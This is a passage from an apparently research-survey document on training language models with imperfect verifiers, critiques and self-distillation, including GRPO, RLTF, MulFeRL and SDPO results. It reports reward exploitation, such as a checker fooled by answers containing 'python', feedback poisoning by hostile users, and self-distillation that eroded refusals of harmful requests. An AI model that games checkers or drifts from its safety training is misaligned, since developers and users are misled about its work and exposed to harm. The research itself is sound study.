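A checker's J is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has a J of 0.7, so the model learns more slowly but in the right direction. If J is zero, the model learns nothing useful, and if J is negative, it learns the wrong thing. In one cited study, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a Qwen model's final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%.

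Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more harmful. In another of the surveyed experiments, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Such errors may help explain DPO's trouble with the small supervisor. Ye and colleagues note that such a supervisor's mistakes tend to be systematic, and DPO can exploit a systematic preference for some feature of bad answers.

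When supervision is reliable, reinforcement learning can add little to training on demonstrations. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) examines this on the task of diagnosing failures in AI model training. In a pilot, SFT on 1,200 correct demonstrations raised the score on hard cases to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO moved the untrained model only from 0.311 to 0.314. Fifteen steps is a very short run, but reinforcement learning also added only modest gains in the full study. The mistakes left after SFT were mostly the same in every attempt, which gives GRPO few differences to learn from.

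The best evidence for training directly on imperfect feedback comes from tasks that no program can check. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, with language models grading the answers against lists of criteria. Three frontier models then scored the trained models. Those trained with the inexpensive judge Gemma 4 26B scored on average one point below those trained with the best judge tested, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Plesner and colleagues picked this judge after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance might do worse.

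Neither this study nor the other experiments with GRPO included ILR, so it is unknown whether repairing the dataset would beat online reinforcement learning under the same unreliable supervisor. In the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, training with the weakest judge left the smallest model well below its untrained level. Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier models' verdicts about as well as Gemma 4 26B did, but another copy of Qwen3 8B trained on its grades also ended up worse than before training.

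## Learning from the model's own second attempt during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF) adds critiques to a training loop like GRPO's, which trains a model on its own answers using scores from a checker. The model answers a question, reads a critique of its answer and tries again. Training then teaches it to give the better second answer on its first attempt, because it will have no critique when it is in use. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) described this problem and tested two solutions in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. Self-distillation trains the model on its own second attempts, and critique prediction trains it to write the critique.

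ILF also used critiques to produce revisions and then trained on those revisions, but mostly for a fixed set of answers. In RLTF, the critic responds to new answers throughout training, so the critiques address the model's current mistakes.

### Two attempts at one puzzle

In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in training, had to find the shortest path through a grid with obstacles. It wrote that it could not move down from the second cell of the top row and concluded that no path existed. The critic, Qwen3-235B, which is about 30 times as large, replied that the cell below was open and listed the cells that lead to the destination. Llama's second attempt gave the right moves.

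Llama wrote this correction, but the critic supplied the answer. The same thing happened with an arithmetic mistake in a competition problem, where the critique contained the correct total. The critic's instructions call for concrete hints and do not forbid giving the solution.

The prompt for the second attempt instructs the model to write a fresh solution without mentioning the critique. This should prevent the stray remarks about revising that spoiled some of the data in later versions of Constitutional AI, but it doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, where each islander either always tells the truth or always lies, the critic objected that Llama had assumed without proof that one islander was honest. The second attempt ends with the right answer after 14 steps of general remarks about truth tables and contradictions, none of which derives it. Because the reward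 depends on the final answer, training reinforces this text as strongly as it would a real proof.

### Why the exact correction fails

The model writes its second attempt with its first answer and the critique in the prompt, but in use it will see only the question. Reinforcement learning is supposed to raise the average reward of answers to the bare question. In principle, second attempts can still provide that average:

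average reward = sum over all answers of p(answer | prompt) × R

= sum over all answers of p(answer | prompt, critique) × w × R

with w = p(answer | prompt) / p(answer | prompt, critique)

Here R is the reward, and "critique" stands for both the critique and the first answer. The second line averages over second attempts, each weighted by w. It is exact as long as every answer possible without the critique is still possible with it. Suppose the model gives the right answer 10% of the time without a critique and 80% of the time with one. Each right second attempt then has weight 0.10/0.80 = 0.125, and the weighted average reward is 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.10, which is the model's success rate without the critique.

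The problem is that the weight of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. The table shows this product when every token has the same ratio.

| Tokens in the answer | Weight if each ratio is 0.95 | Weight if each ratio is 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 132 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |

Song and colleagues measured the mismatch on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. The log probabilities with and without the critique differed by an average of 0.129 per token and 142 per answer, and a difference of 142 corresponds to a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁶². The per-token differences had a standard deviation of 0.55. If these differences varied independently, an answer of 1,100 tokens whose total was one standard deviation above average would weigh tens of millions of times as much as an average one, so a single answer would determine almost the whole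 update.

The weights average exactly one over all possible second attempts. If nearly all of them are close to zero, a few very rare answers must have very large weights. A training run with eight second attempts per question will almost never draw one of those answers, so most updates will be close to zero and an occasional one will be huge. The exact correction is right on average, but only over far more samples than anyone can draw. Relabelled robot rollouts had the same problem, and the researchers there also gave up the full product.

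Song and colleagues tried two ways of clipping the ratios, which means ignoring how far a ratio goes beyond set limits. Training remained unstable with both. Dropping the weight altogether worked better, and gives the update

A × gradient of log p(second attempt | prompt)

where A is the reward minus a baseline.

This update is biased. In the example with success rates of 10% and 80%, it pushes the right answer up eight times as hard as the exact version would on average. Some of this bias is useful, because the critique is meant to make the model more likely to produce an answer it seldom finds by itself. But the model also learns anything else the critique brought into the second attempt, including an unexplained jump to the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reduces the mismatch another way, by keeping the first attempt and rescoring it with the critique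 in view.

### A baseline from the first attempts

A baseline is a typical reward that the algorithm subtracts from each answer's reward, so that it reinforces answers that do better than expected and discourages those that do worse. GRPO uses the group's average reward. Using the average reward of the second attempts as their baseline fails when the critiques work well.

Suppose the model gets a puzzle right in two of eight first attempts and in all eight second attempts. The second attempts average 1, so A is zero for each of them, and the model learns nothing from eight correct solutions to a puzzle it usually gets wrong. If second attempts succeed 95% of the time, all eight would succeed in 66% of groups.

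With the first attempts as the baseline, A is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for each correct second attempt. A shrinks as the model gets better at solving the puzzle unaided, and reaches zero once every attempt is right. Song and colleagues also considered subtracting only the reward of the first attempt that each second attempt revises. They rejected this because it is noisier and gives no weight to a correct second attempt that follows a correct first one. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) describes another option for subjective tasks, which puts first and second answers in one GRPO group so that they share an average.

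The researchers prove that the first-attempt baseline leaves the average update unchanged, but the proof relies on the weight w, which their final method drops. The evidence for this baseline is therefore mainly experimental. In tests on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics, it did clearly better than using the average of the second attempts as the baseline.

### SFT on correct second attempts

If the baseline is zero and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the update is the gradient of log p(second attempt | prompt) for right answers and zero for wrong ones. This is ordinary SFT on successful revisions, much like ILF for code, where automatic tests selected the repairs. With a baseline of 0.25, a wrong second attempt has an advantage A of −0.25, so the update makes it less likely.

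The two methods coincide on the hardest questions, however. If every first attempt fails, the first-attempt baseline is also zero, and self-distillation again learns only from correct second attempts. Its advantage over SFT must come from questions that the model sometimes answers correctly by itself. (The full algorithm also includes ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts, with a much smaller weight, and that part can learn from a failed second attempt when others in its group succeed.)

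Song and colleagues got worse results on both mathematics and Knights and Knaves when they replaced self-distillation with SFT on the correct second attempts. SFT did worse even than self-distillation with the poorer baseline, so learning from failures seems to matter.

SFT on successful retries can improve on plain reinforcement learning. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model write a reflection on a failed attempt and then try again. They combined reinforcement learning on the first attempt, the reflection and the retry with SFT on the successful retries, leaving the reflection out of the SFT prompt. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an average reward of 0.87, compared with 0.06 for plain reinforcement learning. When the model saw its first attempt and a general request to do better instead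 of a reflection, it reached 0.59, so retrying with the first attempt in view accounted for much of the gain. On FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, the method needed the reflection to beat plain reinforcement learning. It scored 0.94 with the reflection and 0.60 without it, compared with 0.86 for plain reinforcement learning.

A later test on software engineering was less favourable. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, adapted this method to Qwen3.5-4B and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks. The success rate rose only from 44.2% to 45.6%, while GRPO reached 48.0%. They suspect that the distribution mismatch limited the method, since the reflection shaped the retry but was missing from the prompt in training. The gap to GRPO is only 12 tasks, so it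 could be due to chance.

### Large gains on puzzles, small ones in mathematics

Song and colleagues compared their two methods with GRPO trained on one attempt and GRPO trained on both attempts, where the second attempt follows a critique. The table shows the share of test problems that Llama solved on the first attempt, without a critique. In Binary Matrix, the model finds the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and DAPO and DeepMath are separate sets of training problems.

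| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |

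Giving the model critiques and rewarding both attempts was usually not enough. On Knights and Knaves, GRPO on two attempts raised accuracy after a critique to 0.636 but left first attempts at 0.352, slightly below GRPO on one attempt. The model had learned to use critiques but still depended on them. On Binary Matrix, however, GRPO on two attempts came close to the new methods.

Each puzzle test had only 200 problems, but the lead over GRPO on Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path is far too large to be due to chance. Critique prediction's lead over self-distillation on Knights and Knaves is less certain, at about 16 puzzles.

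Before training, critiques helped least on the puzzles where they later made the most difference. They raised Llama's accuracy on MATH500 from 0.376 to 0.583, but on Knights and Knaves only from 0.058 to 0.119, and they didn't help at all on Shortest Path. The model probably had to learn how to use the critiques before it could produce second attempts worth learning from.

The gains in mathematics were much smaller, two to four percentage points over GRPO on one attempt with DAPO and four to eight with DeepMath. Song and colleagues point to the difference between training and test problems. The same program generated the training and test puzzles, whereas MATH500 comes from a different source than the mathematics training problems. The creative writing results fit this explanation, since self-distillation had a larger lead on LitBench than on WritingBench. On LitBench, which has separate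 stories for training and testing, self-distillation scored 8.80 out of 10 and GRPO on one attempt scored 6.83. The same trained models scored 6.71 and 5.92 on WritingBench, which also includes business, legal and academic writing.

But the puzzles also differ from mathematics in other ways. A single procedure solves every Shortest Path puzzle, so a critic that keeps recommending a systematic search can teach the model most of what it needs, whereas no single procedure solves every competition mathematics problem. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, also found mathematics difficult for a different method of learning from critiques, which remained less effective than plain reinforcement learning on hard problems.

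In another experiment, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the model's answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so the content of the critiques matters. A critique can explain a mistake, but it can also give away the answer, as in the grid example. The experiment removed both kinds of information, so it remains unclear which is responsible.

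### Predicting the critique

Critique prediction needs no rewritten answer. The model sees a question and its own first answer and learns to write what the critic wrote about them:

critique loss = −log p(critique | prompt, first answer)

The loss applies only to the words of the critique, not to the answer. Song and colleagues added this loss, with a weight of 0.2, to GRPO on two attempts. Their experiments therefore still included second attempts, but the model never had to imitate one without seeing the critique, so the weight w does not apply.

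One reason learning to criticise answers can help a model write better ones is that critiques provide a signal when rewards provide almost none. Before training, Llama solved about one Knights and Knaves puzzle in 17, and the number of attempts needed to estimate even one component of the reward-based update grows in inverse proportion to this success rate. Every failed attempt still comes with a full critique. Song and colleagues also show, for a simplified model early in training, that predicting critiques can change parts of the network's internal representation that rewards hardly affect, but they do not prove that these changes lead to higher rewards.

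Critique prediction had failed badly for Luo and colleagues, but they used it by itself, with short, general critiques. Here the critiques were specific, and the model kept practising the task itself through reinforcement learning. The critic's style may also affect which of the two new methods does better. Critique prediction led on the puzzles and MATH500, and self-distillation led on both writing tests. The researchers suggest that first and second attempts differ less in creative writing, which would make the second attempts easier to imitate.

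A model trained this way can also criticise its own answers after training. Song and colleagues let such a model revise its answers for several rounds without an outside critic, and its accuracy rose, then levelled off. Its accuracy rose more than that of models trained only with rewards, including one rewarded for useful self-criticism.

Light and colleagues dropped training on answers entirely. Their agent attempts a programming task, explains in writing what went right or wrong, and trains only on that explanation. After 20 updates, Qwen3.5-4B solved 49.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 48.0% for GRPO after 40 updates. When a stronger OpenAI model wrote the explanations, the score was 46.0%. These differences are small for a test of 500 tasks, but training on explanations alone at least matched reinforcement learning and took much less time.

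Before this training, the model failed all 64 attempts at each of two tasks, so GRPO would have had no successes to compare with the failures. After 40 updates on its own explanations, the model solved one task in 1.75% of attempts and the other in 3.29%.

### MulFeRL: critiques only where every attempt fails

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques only for questions the model gets wrong on every attempt, which plain reinforcement learning can't learn from. The model first makes eight attempts at each question. If some are right and some wrong, training proceeds with ordinary GRPO, and if all are right, the question is skipped. If all are wrong, GPT-4o writes one critique of the whole group, and the model makes eight new attempts with that critique inserted into its reasoning. The model gets up to two such rounds, and if every attempt still fails, the question has no effect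 on training.

When only some of the new attempts succeed, GRPO compares them with each other. When all of them succeed, GRPO has nothing to compare, which is the same failure that made the average of second attempts a poor baseline for Song and colleagues. MulFeRL solves it with a preference-margin loss, which pairs each new correct answer with a wrong answer from the round before:

loss = −log σ( τ × [s(correct answer) − s(wrong answer) − γ] )

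Here s is the answer's log-ratio against a frozen reference model, divided by its length in tokens, and τ and γ are constants. The loss closely resembles DPO, except that only the correct answer's prompt includes the latest critique. Because the two prompts differ, the term that cancels in the derivation of DPO may not cancel here.

MulFeRL also handles the distribution mismatch differently. Self-distillation raises the probability of the second answer under the bare question, although the model wrote it with the critique in the prompt. MulFeRL keeps the critique in the prompt during training, so the answer matches its prompt and the method needs no weight w. But the loss for these answers doesn't train the model to produce them without the critique, so any improvement on the bare question has to carry over through shared parameters.

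The results indicate that it carries over. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 4,000 mathematics problems and tested them without critiques on five mathematics tests and three tests of science and general reasoning. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Critique-GRPO is an earlier method that adds critique-guided revisions to GRPO.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
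| None | 30.2 | 50.3 |
| SFT on revised answers | 33.6 | 53.1 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 61.2 |
| Critique prediction with GRPO | 39.1 | 62.8 |
| Critique-GRPO | 42.8 | 63.7 |
| MulFeRL | 46.3 | 68.4 |

SFT on revised answers did much worse than any form of reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues' version of critique prediction scored about the same as GRPO for one model and slightly higher for the other, which is consistent with its modest gains on MATH500. Li and colleagues also tested the rescoring method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, which averaged 38.8% and 61.5% for the two models, about the same as GRPO. They did not test Song and colleagues' form of self-distillation, which trains on second attempts, so it's unknown whether MulFeRL would beat it.

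In MulFeRL, the new attempts after a critique and the preference loss both improved accuracy. Without the new attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 78.7% to 70.8%, the same as with GRPO. With the new attempts but without the preference loss, it was 76.1%. The extra attempts make each training step slower, especially early on, when the model fails most often.

Critic quality affected every method that used critiques. When training Qwen3-4B, MulFeRL averaged 65.6% with critiques from an untrained copy of the same model and 61.3% with critiques from the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The second figure is no better than GRPO without critiques. Critique prediction fell below GRPO with both critics, to 59.7% and 58.4%. It trains the model on everything the critic writes, including the mistakes, whereas a bad critique in MulFeRL can affect training only if some of the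 attempts that follow it pass the checker.

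## Scoring the first attempt with the feedback in view

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) trains a model on feedback without a written correction. The model answers a question and receives feedback on its answer. The same model then rescores that answer with the feedback in its prompt, which changes the probabilities it gives to each next token. Training moves the probabilities the model gives with only the question in its prompt towards these new ones. Hübotter and colleagues introduced the method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* in January 2026.

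SDPO trains only on first attempts, whereas the self-distillation of Song and colleagues trains on second attempts. SDPO's training text is therefore always what the model writes in reply to the question alone. Rescoring an answer is also much faster than writing a new one.

### The function that should leave out n

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks Qwen3-8B for a short Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model's function returns `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n." It doesn't specify the fix, which is to delete "+ 1" because Python's `range` stops just before its second argument.

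Hübotter and colleagues use the term "self-teacher" for the model with the feedback in its prompt. Its probabilities are close to the plain model's for most of the function but differ sharply where the answer adds 1. The table uses invented probabilities for the token after `range(1, n`.

| Next token | Plain model | Self-teacher | Advantage | Push on the token's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.95 | 0.20 | −1.56 | −0.19 |
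| ) | 0.04 | 0.78 | 2.97 | 0.17 |
| Any other | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

The advantage of a token is

advantage = log [ p(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / p(token | question, earlier tokens) ]

and the loss adds up the divergence between the two distributions at every position in the answer:

loss = sum over positions of KL( plain model ‖ self-teacher )

The divergence at this position is 1.35, and the average advantage is −1.35. The push in the last column is the token's current probability times the difference between its advantage and that average. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage, including those in the correct first line.

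Training holds the self-teacher fixed during each update, because otherwise the loss could be lowered by making the self-teacher ignore the feedback. The researchers compare only the 100 most likely tokens at each position and use a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. They also move the self-teacher's parameters slowly toward the model's. When the self-teacher changed as fast as the model, training eventually diverged.

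### Between imitation and contrast

Like a corrected demonstration, the self-teacher supplies a target that training can reach. The loss is zero once the plain model gives the same probabilities as the self-teacher, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The target also includes probabilities for tokens that the model didn't write, such as the closing bracket in the example, which receives most of the upward push. CUT takes probability away from faulty tokens but has no target for where that probability should go.

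Like training on preference pairs, SDPO directly lowers the probability of a mistake, which SFT on a revision does not do. But SDPO doesn't need a better answer to compare with the mistake, so the model can start learning before it can write a correct answer.

Hübotter and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on one programming problem at a time. On nine very hard problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated independent attempts and 35.6% for a long conversation with the feedback in the prompt. The initial self-teacher failed every attempt on 78% of the researchers' hard problems, so SFT on successful second attempts would have had no training data for those problems.

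The drawback is that SDPO's training signal depends on how well the model interprets the feedback. GRPO computes its advantages from the reward, so on average they favour answers that score well. SDPO has no such guarantee, because if the model misreads the feedback, the training target changes.

### Results on programming problems

The main test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest problems. The self-teacher's prompt contained error messages or failed tests, plus another attempt at the same problem if one had succeeded. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

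The program's output and a successful attempt both helped as feedback. In a shorter run, accuracy reached 39.9% with only the output, 42.6% with only the successful attempt and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt lowered this to 44.5%, because the self-teacher then tended to repeat it. Accuracy also fell when the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer instead of assigning them to individual tokens, but it remained above GRPO's.

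SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size. The lead was slight for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. Larger models are better at using information in their prompts, so they make better self-teachers.

### A retest on new problems

The 48.8% needs a large qualification because the researchers trained on all 131 problems, using half of each problem's tests, and then evaluated the model on the same problems with the full set of tests. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained on half the problems and evaluated on the other half. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after 200 training steps.

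| Model | SDPO, training problems with new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO taught the models to solve the training problems but not to program better in general. It did learn faster at first, and led GRPO on the training problems after 80 steps, about where the original comparison ended. But with the two Qwen models, GRPO overtook it on those problems after about 160 steps.

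A likely cause is the successful attempt in the self-teacher's prompt. The model can lower its loss by learning that particular program, and it wrote fewer distinct programs per problem after SDPO. Feedback without a solution might lead to less memorisation, but Adhinarta and colleagues did not test error messages alone.

An ideal self-teacher would multiply each answer's probability by e^(reward/β), as in the derivation of DPO. They also prove that moving the model towards this teacher would change it in the direction that raises average reward fastest. For Qwen3-8B, they compared actual updates with the direction that raises reward on new problems. The cosine was 0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO, so a small SDPO step would be expected to make the model slightly worse at new problems. SDPO's updates were consistently in the wrong direction and varied much less between runs than GRPO's.

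### Forgetting

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with an off-policy version of self-distillation, in which the self-teacher writes new answers and the model is trained with SFT on the successful ones. The off-policy version is close to training on corrected demonstrations. The last column averages scores on four tests of instruction following, writing and knowledge that were not used in training.

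| Training | LiveCodeBench v6 (%) | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| SFT on the self-teacher's answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |

SDPO forgot least, but it led SFT by only one point, and SFT kept slightly more of the ability to follow exact instructions. SDPO can also forget more than GRPO. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with agents in which SDPO lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 34.4 to 31.0, while GRPO left it at 34.3. Training on the model's own text evidently doesn't prevent forgetting if the target probabilities are poor.

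### Critiques that follow the answer's own steps

In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems and varied what the self-teacher's prompt contained. One self-teacher was given a reference solution, and another was given a step-by-step critique of the answer, written by a larger model, QwQ-32B. The table gives results on 30 test problems with 12 attempts each.

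| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Most common answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72 | 26.67 |
| Self-distillation with reference solution | 30.56 | 43.33 |
| Self-distillation with step-aligned critique | 35.83 | 56.67 |

Training with critiques scored 16.11 points higher than GRPO and 5.27 points higher than training with reference solutions. Kara and Ersoy explain the 5.27-point difference by looking at individual tokens. A reference solution usually uses a different method or notation from the model's answer, so the self-teacher gives lower probabilities to most of that answer, even when every step is right. With the critique, probabilities fell mainly around the error and rose for the correct steps before it.

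This effect required the critic to copy the correct steps word for word. When it wrote only that a step was correct, the self-teacher again lowered the probability of correct text. The critic also rewrote the first wrong step and continued from there, so these critiques are close to revisions. However, the correction goes into the self-teacher's prompt instead of becoming the training target.

The lead over GRPO may also have another cause. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and Kara and Ersoy switched it on for the self-teacher and off for the model in training. Adhinarta and colleagues examined this arrangement with reference solutions. For a model of the same size, switching on the self-teacher's thinking mode added 7.6 points. For Qwen3-8B, the solution to a different problem worked as well as the right one, and omitting the solution worked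 better. Apparently, much of what the model learned was to reason at length with thinking mode off.

This doesn't affect the comparison between critiques and reference solutions, which used the same thinking settings. But that 5.27-point difference is 19 of 360 attempts, and the researchers used the test problems to pick the best checkpoint for each measure.

### Finding the error before scoring it

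Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for critiques in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*. They marked the first error in hundreds of wrong solutions to logic puzzles and mathematics problems. They then compared how much the self-teacher's probabilities changed just after the error with how much they changed after correct sentences in the same solution. On this measure, a score of zero means the probabilities changed no more after the error than after correct text.

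For Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles, the score was −0.17 with a reference solution in the prompt and 0.75 with a critique that GPT-5.2 wrote using the same solution. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error requires the model to compare two texts until it finds where they differ. A model can do this while writing a critique, but not while assigning probabilities to tokens that are already written. The critic's skill also matters, since Qwen's critiques of its own answers gave a score of only 0.16.

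Each critique consisted of a quotation from the faulty sentence and a reason. The quotation did most to concentrate the change at the error, while the reason did most to lower the probability of the mistaken text. Without the reason, a larger self-teacher sometimes made that text more likely.

In a small training test with 320 logic puzzles, the researchers added critiques, reference solutions, or both to GRPO and tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on larger puzzles. GRPO alone reached 50.9% accuracy. Adding critiques raised this by 5.5 points, adding a reference solution raised it by 5.8, and adding both brought it to 60.6%. Reference solutions therefore helped when training also used GRPO's reward. With the model as its own critic, accuracy was 59.3%, nearly as high as with the stronger critic. Every critic had a reference solution, though, so this isn't evidence that a model can find its mistakes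 unaided.

### Agents that see only what happened next

An agent that uses software tools gets feedback after every action, but this feedback is usually a result, such as a list of orders or an error message. Guo and colleagues tested SDPO with this feedback on τ-bench Retail, where an agent handles customer-service requests, and on AppWorld, where it writes code to complete tasks in everyday apps. The table gives Qwen3-8B's success rates in per cent.

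| Training | τ-bench Retail | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 22.6 |
| SDPO with tool results | 36.8 | 25.0 |
| SDPO with tool results, correct outcomes and success labels | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| GRPO | 39.1 | 32.1 |
| SDPO with tool results, plus predicting them | 43.2 | 35.7 |

Putting feedback in the prompt improved the agent only modestly, and adding the correct outcome made it worse than before training. The best method also trained the agent to predict the result of each action, much as critique prediction trains a model to write the critic's words.

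The self-teacher's performance suggests why prediction helped. In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, without prediction training, the self-teacher succeeded at 30.1% of the retail tasks, hardly more than the 29.4% of the model learning from it. With prediction training, the self-teacher reached 46.7% and the model 38.7%. Knowing the result of an action is of little use to an agent that doesn't understand how actions lead to results. Prediction training without self-distillation lowered the success rate to 20.1%.

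*Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a similar problem. With only one attempt per problem, self-distillation on raw feedback made the model worse, because the feedback showed that an attempt had failed but not which decision caused the failure. The paper proposes having the model first explain the failure in words. After a failed attempt, another method, HINT-SD, identifies the actions that contributed to the failure and trains only on those. *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) reports that this worked better than training on the whole attempt, in which most actions need no correction.

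### Learning from users' replies

People who use chatbots constantly comment on answers without meaning to provide training data. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies SDPO to these comments by putting the user's next message in the self-teacher's prompt. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies, "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." With the complaint in its prompt, the self-teacher assigns a lower probability to the words after "YES".

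The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations filtered for signs of feedback. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following exact instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Training on unfiltered conversations produced gains about half as large and slightly lowered performance on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

Older GPT models had written the answers in these conversations, so the training was off-policy. Qwen probably did not improve by imitating those answers, because SFT on them lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's win rate from 37.9% to 18.9%, whereas SDPO raised it to 46.1%. The useful signal must have come from the users' replies.

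Many user replies have nothing to do with the model's previous answer. For example, one user asked for the product of two numbers after the model had drafted an email. The advantages were close to zero, so the model learned almost nothing from the reply. This means there is no need to filter out such replies.

Deciding how widely a relevant reply should apply is harder. Correcting a wrong date helps every user, but someone who asks for a rhyming answer may want it only once. SDPO can adapt to personal taste quickly. After a model trained on 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, judges preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. A developer would not want one person's taste to change the model for everyone. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each reply into general corrections, requests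 that apply only under certain conditions, and remarks to ignore. Self-distillation puts the general corrections into the model's default behaviour, and a separate set of parameters handles the conditional requests.

False or hostile feedback is a further risk. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish a well-meant reply from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) offers mildly reassuring evidence from a different method, in which agents learn from feedback through a rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers. Their score rose from 21.3 to 29.0 even when 80% of the written comments were deliberately misleading. But the numerical ratings remained accurate, and the same method reached 28.2 without any user feedback. The agents seem to have learned little from the misleading comments,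 whereas SDPO has no separate rating to rely on.

### Lost doubts and weakened refusals

On science and tool-use tasks, SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, which Hübotter and colleagues present as more efficient reasoning. In one GRPO answer, the model wrote "Wait" 25 times and remarked that it was going in circles. The corresponding SDPO answer was correct and a seventh as long.

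Shorter reasoning can also mean that the model has stopped checking its work. Because a self-teacher can see the solution, it gives low probability to words that express doubt, such as "wait" and "perhaps". In use, the model has no solution to look at and may need those doubts. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites several studies that found this kind of damage, especially in models trained to reason at length. *DemoPSD* (2026) describes a related failure called privileged information leakage, in which the model picks up habits that make sense only with access to that information, such as stating a number it has not worked out.

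Critiques may do less harm here than solutions. In Maniparambil and colleagues' study of logic puzzles, a self-teacher given a critique ranked a word such as "Wait" or "But" first at 23.9% of the examined positions after an error, compared with 7.7% after correct text. With a reference solution, the figure was 4.9% in both places. A self-teacher given a critique of a specific mistake can make the model more likely to stop and reconsider.

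Repeated self-distillation can also weaken safety training. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with models that refused every harmful request in a small training set. A simulated user praised the refusals, and the models trained on their own answers with this praise in the self-teacher's prompt. Over many rounds, the share of other harmful requests that Qwen3 14B complied with rose from 31% to as much as 55%. Compliance rose similarly when fixed, harmless phrases replaced the user's replies.

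Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that any addition to the prompt slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few words, which largely determine whether the model refuses. Each trained model becomes the next self-teacher, so these small changes can build up. In a separate test with a fixed phrase and off-policy training, larger models deteriorated more, perhaps because they respond more strongly to their prompts. The same sensitivity makes them better at learning from useful feedback. When training went on long enough, the models stopped giving sensible answers, and some just repeated the feedback.

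## Whether corrected behaviour carries over to new situations

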